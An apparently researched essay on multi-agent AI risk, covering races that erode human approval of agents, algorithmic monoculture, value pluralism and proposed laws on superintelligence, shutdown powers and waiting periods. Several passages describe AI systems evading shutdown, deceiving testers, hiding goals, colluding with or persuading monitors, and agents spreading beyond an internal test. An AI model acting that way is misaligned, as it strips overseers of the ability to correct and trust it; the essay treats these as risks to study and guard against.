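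One objection is that shareholders need oxygen too, so software that really served them would not use it up. Keeping people alive would also take only a small share of a very productive economy's output. The story is plausible only if owners gradually lose control, for example because each board stops reviewing its software's decisions in order to keep up with rivals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example of competition going wrong. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. If thousands of assistants did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty, even though each assistant had served its user well.

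AI developers also compete, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that a race to build superintelligence could lead them to spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for testing and avoid control methods that slow a system down.

### A game in which both sides loosen restraints

Suppose two freight companies, Fenwick and Garrow, use AI agents to negotiate contracts worth £20 million a year in profit. Each company can require a person to approve large deals, or let its agent act alone. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one lets its agent act alone, that company answers customers faster and takes £16 million, leaving £4 million for its rival. But each unsupervised agent causes accidents that cost both companies £4 million a year, because they use the same ports and warehouses.

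| Fenwick's choice | Fenwick's profit if Garrow keeps human approval | Fenwick's profit if Garrow drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | £10 million | £0 |
| Drop human approval | £12 million | £2 million |

Fenwick earns £2 million more by dropping human approval, whatever Garrow does, and Garrow faces the same choice. Both therefore drop it and earn £2 million each, when they could have earned £10 million each if both had kept it. Technology that only made the agents more obedient would not help, because they are already doing what their companies want.

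The companies can both have reason to keep human approval if they compete repeatedly. Suppose Garrow keeps approval as long as Fenwick does, but drops it permanently if Fenwick drops it. By dropping approval, Fenwick would gain £2 million in the first year and lose £8 million in every later year. Keeping it is the better choice if the contest has more than a 20% chance each year of continuing for another year.

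This solution has two weaknesses. First, Garrow has to be able to see what Fenwick did, but companies can change an agent's instructions in private. Second, the threat of retaliation works only if there are later years in which to carry it out. A developer who expected superintelligence to bring a permanent lead would have little reason to fear retaliation, so restraint could fail when it matters most.

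### Which differences cause the harm

Fenwick and Garrow have the same values, since each wants profit for itself. They fall into the trap because their agents serve different owners, and two identical copies of one model would do the same. If both agents tried to maximise the companies' combined profit, they would keep human approval, because that profit would be £20 million with two supervised agents, £12 million with one and £4 million with none. A universal model specification requiring every system to serve its own deployer would therefore leave the game unchanged. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that capable, well-aligned agents with very similar goals can still produce disastrous outcomes.

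Different values can make cooperation easier. If Norland wants medicines that add the most years of life and Sudland wants medicines for the sickest patients, they can swap supplies and both be better off. Two countries that wanted exactly the same medicines would have to compete for them.

Differences in restraint are more dangerous than differences in taste because they can let competition favour the least restrained systems. If Fenwick stops requiring human approval and Garrow still requires it, Garrow earns nothing and may close. After enough such contests, only companies with unsupervised agents would remain.

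Different values can also make bargaining harder, because each side knows less about what the other will accept. Suppose Norland's system offers Sudland part of 100 units of river water, and neither country gets any water unless they agree. Norland thinks there is a 70% chance that Sudland will accept 30 units and a 30% chance that it will insist on 60. Offering 60 guarantees Norland 40 units. Offering 30 gives it a 70% chance of keeping 70, or 49 on average, so it offers 30. The talks fail 30% of the time, even though a deal was possible.

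Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent this, because Sudland has good reason to exaggerate what it needs. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems might find ways to prove private facts about themselves, since other systems can inspect their code. Systems built from the same model may also be better at predicting one another, which is an advantage of similarity, but systems that understand each other well can also collude.

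The available experiments give little reason to blame different values for most failures. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, which tested 15 language models on sharing a lake's fish or a pasture and on limiting pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In another experiment, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, even from a neutral start. Both experiments used copies of the same model within each group, so differences between models cannot explain the results. These models are now old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

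### The costs of relying on one system

A single system used in many places can fail in all of them at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each use diagnostic software with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If their systems fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one hospital has a failure that year, but almost no chance that all 100 do. If they share one system with one flaw, there is a 99% chance that none has a failure and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but patients can't go to another hospital if all of them fail at once.

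Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, can do harm even when the algorithm works properly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group can make worse decisions after all its members switch to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods they used before.

In an invented example of how this can happen, two hospitals each want to hire one surgeon from the same three applicants. One applicant is worth 10 points to the hospital that hires her, and the other two add nothing. The hospitals choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

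Each hospital's own panel ranks the outstanding surgeon first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A commercial program does better, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%, but it gives both hospitals the same list.

If both hospitals use the program, they hire the first two names on one list, so they miss the outstanding surgeon 15% of the time. If both use their own panels, the first hospital misses her 40% of the time, but the second hires from its own list. She is first on that list 60% of the time, and another 10% of the time the only person above her is the one the first hospital hired. So when the first hospital misses her, the second also misses her 30% of the time, which means both miss her only 12% of the time.

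| One hospital's choice | Expected points if the other uses its own panel | Expected points if the other uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Own panel | 4.40 | 4.05 |
| Program | 5.05 | 4.25 |

Each hospital does better with the program whatever the other does, so both adopt it and each gets 4.25 points instead of 4.40. The program gives better advice than either panel, but when both hospitals use it, they lose a second opinion. With these numbers, the problem arises only if the program ranks the best surgeon first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, a hospital would keep its own panel if the other used the program. Above it, the program is good enough to make up for the lost opinion.

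In Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, firms lose little by sharing an algorithm. In one example with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two firms, the total falls by about 4%. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect or even helps.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study a broader version of the hiring model, with any number of firms. They find that the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms settle on, provided every source of advice is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the best arrangement is at most five times as good. With no restriction on how bad the advice is, the loss can grow with the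 number of firms.

A good shared tool therefore seems to do only modest harm in everyday use, at least in hiring. A biased or faulty one is more worrying, because if every employer uses a program that undervalues a certain kind of applicant, those applicants may be unable to find work anywhere.

### The argument for pluralism

A single set of values would also give enormous power to whoever chose it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of helping one actor gain a decisive lead, which it could use to stabilise the world if cooperation were about to fail. Such an actor could end the freight companies' game by punishing anyone who dropped human approval, but nobody would be strong enough to correct its mistakes.

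Lehrer (2025) argues in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* that the greatest danger is a single morality for all AI. Tech Policy Press and the R Street Institute, a think tank that Lehrer heads, both published the essay. Lehrer follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that good things such as justice and mercy can conflict and that no calculation can fully reconcile them. For example, medical ethics requires a doctor to admit a mistake to a patient, while the doctor's lawyer has a duty to advise silence. Both codes are reasonable because they belong to different jobs.

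The essay compares differences between AI systems to firebreaks, the gaps that stop a forest fire from spreading. If all systems shared the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. Lehrer also expects a thousand superintelligent systems with different moral educations to debate and restrain one another.

The comparison with firebreaks works well for shared flaws but less well for superintelligence, because AI systems, unlike trees on opposite sides of a firebreak, might fight each other or make a deal at people's expense. Lehrer illustrates the danger of uniformity with a computer game in which a machine turns the universe into paperclips. But adding a second machine with a different terrible goal would not make people safe, as in Carlsmith's world of rival office-supply maximisers. Today's AI systems may also be less varied than the number of AI companies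 suggests, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Why the danger depends on the domain

Financial regulators mostly worry about systems acting alike, such as trading agents that all sell at once. Lenders' methods had grown too alike before the 2008 financial crisis, even without modern AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed.

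Researchers who study conflict worry more about a mix of values than about one shared set, because rivals with opposed aims can misjudge each other and start a war that neither wanted. A single reckless participant may be enough to start one.

The hospital arithmetic helps to explain the disagreement. With 100 independent systems, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure a year, compared with 1% for a single shared design. Independent systems are still safer if disaster requires most of them to fail together, as in a banking panic, but they are much more dangerous if one failure is enough, as when any of them could start a nuclear war or release a dangerous virus.

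| Domain | Danger if the systems are alike | Danger if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | They sell together or learn to collude | Less restrained traders drive out cautious ones |
| Hiring and lending | One error shuts the same people out everywhere | Similar applicants get different answers |
| Military crises | They share a tendency to escalate | Each misjudges what the other will accept |
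| AI that monitors other AI | The monitor misses the same problems or colludes | The monitor misreads an unfamiliar system |

Whether variety or uniformity is safer depends on the setting. A government could reasonably want banks to use different trading models while insisting that every military system keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons.

### Common prohibitions with variety elsewhere

Lehrer proposes a compromise. All AI systems would have to obey firm laws, such as those against murder and child abuse, and systems doing dangerous professional work would also follow that profession's code. Within those limits, developers and users could give systems different moral outlooks. This fits the distinction between restraint and taste. If a binding rule required both freight companies to keep human approval, their game would end, but the companies could still differ about prices, routes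 and customers.

However, if every developer trains its models to obey a common rule in the same way, one trick may get them all to break it. It would be safer to agree on the rule but enforce it by several independent methods. Suppose three monitoring systems each catch 90% of forbidden actions. If their mistakes are independent, one forbidden action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 50 in 1,000 get past.

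Critch and David Krueger suggest in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that having many different groups jointly oversee powerful AI would be a further safeguard. Developers would have less incentive to race, and no group could take risks that only it found acceptable.

The compromise becomes much less certain once systems are far more capable than the people who oversee them. A minister may understand a ban on attacking power grids but be unable to tell whether a 10,000-step plan for running a grid contains an attack, so other AI systems would have to check it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such checking depends on the systems not colluding, and that researchers have rarely tested whether existing safety schemes would still work if they did.

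Lehrer replies that even a superintelligence would depend on servers, energy, laws and markets, which people can divide among separate institutions. This would slow a system that needed to control all of them. MIRI would answer that a superintelligent system could deceive or break into each institution. The compromise is more promising if several systems have similar abilities, at least one strong system reliably protects people, and the overseers can verify what it tells them. If one system were far ahead of the rest, neither its rivals nor people could enforce the prohibitions.

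### What experiments would have to show

Most experiments so far cannot separate the effect of different values from the effect of competing interests. Researchers could do so by running the same tasks, such as sharing a fishery or settling a border dispute, with four kinds of group:

| | Agents work for the same owner | Agents work for rival owners |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained values | Measures how often they fail by mistake | Measures the harm from competition |
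| Different trained values | Measures the harm from different values | Measures both together |

The agents would need equal abilities, so that a weak model's mistakes did not look like a clash of values. If rival agents with the same values destroyed the fishery in 40% of runs, and rival agents with different values destroyed it in 41%, different values would add almost nothing to the danger. If the second figure were 80%, that would strongly support the divergence argument. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 400 runs with each kind of group.

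Researchers should also record the worst results, because a mixed group might do better on average but occasionally fail much worse. Hammond and colleagues propose related questions, such as whether agents become more aggressive when training rewards them for beating others rather than for doing well. An experiment could test whether the least restrained agents win by starting with a few of them in a cautious group, letting successful agents multiply, and counting how many cautious ones remain after 50 rounds.

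Testing real products together would be harder, because developers may not want to share models with competitors. A government institute could run the tests for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, and looking for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent passed its own safety tests.

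No experiment can include a superintelligence, but researchers could test how well common prohibitions hold as the gap in ability between agents and their monitors widens. They could give strong agents the chance to take a forbidden shortcut while progressively weaker monitors watch, first using monitors built from the agents' own model and then monitors from other developers. If violations stayed rare until the monitors were several generations behind, the compromise would look fairly robust. If violations rose sharply with a gap of one generation, or if the agents persuaded the monitors to ignore them, common prohibitions would offer little protection against systems far more capable than their overseers.

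## What regulation would change

Someone has to write common prohibitions and check that companies obey them, and governments have already started. Many laws already apply to AI used in electricity, elections and finance, so the divergence argument is wrong to assume that AI is unregulated. Some of these laws make divergence worse by requiring models in different countries to answer the same question differently.

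### Law that already applies

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It classes some other uses as high-risk, including AI intended to influence how people vote and AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

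Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice for these duties lists hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

Older laws cover banks, electricity companies and online platforms whether or not they use AI.

| Domain | EU duties that already apply | An important gap |
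|---|---|---|
| Power | Operators must manage cyber risks and give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | The AI Act's duties for safety components have not started |
| Elections | The largest online platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections | An assistant that voters consult by themselves is probably not "intended" to influence votes |
| Finance | Banks must test their defences, and trading firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once | The AI Act does not class trading agents as high-risk, even if many of them would sell together |

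The gap for elections matters most, because popular assistants could reach far more voters than any campaign. The Act also excludes military and national security uses. Most of its duties begin when a developer puts a product on the market, but OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

Rules do not always work. American brokers already had a legal duty to block erroneous orders when faulty software nearly bankrupted Knight Capital in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million the next year, a small fraction of its trading losses. In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of the Romanian election, after a court had already annulled the vote.

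The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, but do not require them to hire independent evaluators regularly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to write these laws and a pending Illinois one into federal law, then stop states from adding their own. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that the details of enforcement could matter well beyond California.

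Ordinary liability law applies too. Out-Law describes a British legal taskforce's view that businesses can be liable for AI harms they did not intend, for example when a professional relies on AI without reasonable care. But a court can only award damages after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the damage from a national blackout lasting weeks.

### Three governments' rules on political answers

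China has the most direct rules on model output. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. To test this, a technical standard requires developers to keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether, because developers must keep another 500 questions that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

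An American executive order of July 2025 applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a dogma they should not favour. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company could make a special version for the government, but training one model for everyone might be cheaper.

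The EU bases its AI rules on the rights of the people AI affects, such as privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination. It does not prescribe a chatbot's political opinions.

Suppose a user asks, "Is Taiwan part of China?"

| Rules | What they would require | An answer that would probably comply |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nothing that undermines national unity | Yes, or a refusal to discuss it |
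| United States, for federal purchases | Accuracy, neutrality and openness about uncertainty | Taiwan has its own elected government, Beijing claims the island, and its status is disputed |
| European Union | No particular view | The American answer, or an argument for either side |

A developer could use the same answer in the United States and the European Union but not in China. American and European rules could still conflict on other subjects. If a model ranks job applicants, European law will require its developer to look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. Some corrections, such as adjusting how often the model recommends women, might count as ideological under the American order.

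How regulation affects a model's values depends on how the developer complies. A filter that blocks questions about Taiwan doesn't change the model itself, and the developer can remove it for foreign customers. But China's standard also requires developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. A model trained that way may keep its political leanings when someone downloads it in Brazil. Buyl and colleagues found the kind of gap between Chinese and American models that such rules would produce, but they did not isolate the cause.

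Regulation would therefore make values more alike only if governments agreed on the content of the rules, and they disagree most about politics. An unregulated company might train one model for the whole world because it is cheaper, but three governments with firm views could force it to train a separate model for each.

### Which link each proposal would break

Several proposals from 2026 were written mainly to prevent superintelligence, unlike any of the laws above. They target different steps in the process, from building a harmful system to being unable to stop it.

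| Proposal | What it would do to the chain | Its target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Stop anyone building the system in Britain | AI that could seriously damage UK security by defeating the authorities | Introduced in September without government support |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop anyone building it in America | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity | Unveiled in September, with long odds |
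| UK shutdown amendment | Help people stop the damage | Data centres, or AI inside them, in an emergency | Proposed with support from more than ten MPs |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Help people stop the damage | The most powerful AI systems, if they can cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in July by a Democrat and a Republican |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Slow the building and look for dangerous goals | New frontier models, especially those that help to build their successors | An outline for a law, which Anthropic partly follows already |

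### Banning superintelligence

ControlAI's draft of the British bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. Individuals could go to prison for life, companies could lose 10% of their worldwide turnover, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. The draft would also ban using AI systems to carry out AI research with little human direction, which is one route to superintelligence.

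The offence of recklessness could affect work that companies do today, such as training a model to find security flaws for hospitals. If a developer's work materially improves one of the listed skills, such as breaking into computers without human direction, the court must presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer handled that risk unreasonably, but good intentions would be no defence.

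*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

The main objection to a national ban is that the work would move abroad. The British draft bill does not cover work done wholly outside the country, so a company could train the same system in Texas. The bill's supporters reply that it is a step towards a treaty. The bill would oblige ministers to seek one and to hold an international meeting on the subject in each half of the year. It would also require plans, with an exercise every six months, for keeping government and essential services running if a superintelligent system appeared anywhere. Those plans would be useful even if the ban failed.

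The American bill, as its sponsors Sanders and Casar first described it on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. By 23 September its definition required a system to exceed human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A system that only equalled people would no longer meet that test, but it could still be covered if it was able to disempower humanity.

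Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. If regulators read that literally, the ban would cover many existing chatbots. In March, Sanders had already proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of data centres until Congress passed safeguards.

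Some AI company employees support the ban, but President Trump opposes international control of AI and describes superintelligence as a race with China. Republican losses in the midterms may make Congress more likely to pass the bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

Critics argue that America should not stop without an international agreement, because China might continue. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument against voluntary promises but does not answer the concern about China. A better answer is in the bill, which would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that America pause first to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks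 failed and China kept racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Whether a ban would work therefore depends largely on whether each country could check what the other was doing.

### Powers to switch AI off

Shutdown powers let companies keep building AI but provide a way to stop it if it goes wrong. The American bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

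Britain's amendment targets data centres, so a minister in London could cut off a dangerous system running in Slough, but not the same system running in Virginia. An order to an American developer could cover every copy the developer controls, wherever it runs. Neither order would reach a copy that a criminal had downloaded to private computers.

The American power could also be used earlier than the British one, which would apply only after a suspected compromise of important networks. The American power would cover a system that can cause catastrophic harm. ControlAI's separate ban bill would allow action earlier still, through emergency directions that could stop a system whose dangerous skills were only approaching a risky level. These directions could last up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

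An early shutdown is more likely to work but also more likely to be a mistake. If one warning in 50 is real, officials who act on every warning will interrupt 49 harmless systems for each dangerous one they stop. This might be acceptable for a laboratory experiment but not for software that controls water pressure. A power to slow or restrict a system, which both American and British proposals include in some form, would let officials limit the harm while they investigated.

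MIRI would object that a superintelligent system would evade any shutdown order. Supporters of shutdown powers can reply that weaker systems would probably cause trouble first, as OpenAI's agents did, and that people could still stop those. The powers are worth having for that reason, but they would protect against superintelligence only if officials used them before it escaped.

### Amodei's plan for testing and waiting

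Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the frontier without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. The essay proposes that the law require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally;
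- tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access an employee has;
- a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors;
- a government power to block releases, training or internal use that would put the public at unacceptable risk.

Unlike most existing law, these rules would apply inside the laboratory. The tests could reveal unintended goals if the model did not hide them. The waiting period would give evaluators time to examine the model before it began speeding up research on the next one.

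Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. The company may lengthen both the wait and the delay. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

Some critics think the plan would mainly help Anthropic. The company called for a pause in June, days after filing for its stock market flotation, and sceptics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* saw its warnings as business strategy. A business motive is a good reason to let an agency independent of the companies set the rule, though it does not show that the rule is bad.

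Others think the delays are too short. A company can keep researching with its previous model during the wait, so each generation loses less than the full waiting period:

delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

If the new model makes research twice as fast, the work done with the old model during a 60-day wait would have taken 30 days with the new one. The wait therefore delays research by 30 days, as long as developing the next model takes at least 60 days. Over four such generations, the delay would total 120 days. If each new model made research only 25% faster, the total would be 48 days.

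More detailed models give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the delayed training run would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

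In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Amodei answers that a regulator could lengthen the wait substantially, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. Lifland agrees that practising the method is useful, but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

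The authority to block a model could provide more time than a fixed waiting period, but someone would have to decide when a risk was unacceptable. Lifland supports this authority but expects bitter disputes, because the science of measuring these risks is weak. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, though regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

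### Rules about safety that do not require shared ethics

Rules about values specify which answers or outcomes a system should favour, while safety rules limit what could go wrong whichever it favours. Norland and Sudland may never agree on how to spend a health budget, but both can require hospitals to test their AI, limit what it can control and keep working if the AI fails.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed safety rules for AI developers and public spending to make cyberattacks and biological attacks harder. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. Governments could adopt these measures without agreeing on political issues such as Taiwan or diversity in hiring.

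Each safety measure works at a different stage. Tests can detect dangerous abilities before release. Limits on access keep a customer service agent away from a substation's controls. Recovery plans shorten an outage even if every earlier defence fails.

Safety rules involve some value judgements, such as how much risk to accept. But countries with different moral theories can agree that a month without electricity would be terrible, and they can set different limits above a shared minimum.

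Under these rules, AI systems could still differ in their values. Two systems could pass the same tests and still divide a health budget differently. The rules would mainly keep such differences from becoming disasters, for instance by stopping companies from removing human approval to win customers. They would help much less if a system could deceive its testers and get around the limits on its access.

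### How to tell whether the rules work

A quiet year would prove little, since companies might have been lucky or hidden their incidents. Embedded evaluators could help to estimate how many incidents companies fail to report. If the company and the evaluators search independently, the total is roughly

total incidents = company's count × evaluators' count / number found by both

Suppose a company reports 40 incidents and the evaluators find 30. If 24 appear on both lists, the total is about 50, so the company reported about 80% of them. If only eight appear on both, the total is about 150 and the company reported just over a quarter. Incidents that are hard for anyone to detect would make the true total higher than these estimates.

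Officials could use unannounced drills to test their power to shut down AI systems. They would order a company to stop a system and measure how long every copy took to stop. They would also check whether the water, electricity and payment services that relied on it kept running. If the last copy ran for six hours, or a town lost its water, backing shutdown orders would require better technical controls or more trained staff.

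Anthropic could use its 14-day experiment to test the waiting period by publishing how quickly its researchers completed similar projects with the old and new models. If the new model hardly changed their speed, a 60-day wait would delay their work by only a few days. Evaluators should also record what they discovered during the wait, because a short delay that exposed a dangerous flaw could be more useful than a longer one in which nobody examined the model.

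A ban is harder to judge, because success would mean that forbidden projects didn't happen. A government could test inspectors by secretly running harmless training jobs that resembled a forbidden project. If inspectors found 28 out of 30, a company would have good reason to expect discovery, but if they found only ten, the ban would mostly restrain companies that intended to obey it anyway.

To test how rules about values affect a model, researchers could compare it before and after it was adapted to a country's law, with all filters and system prompts removed. If the two versions' answers about Taiwan no longer differed, the law would have changed only the product built around the model. If those answers still differed, and so did answers on subjects the law never mentioned, regulation would be making the systems' values diverge.
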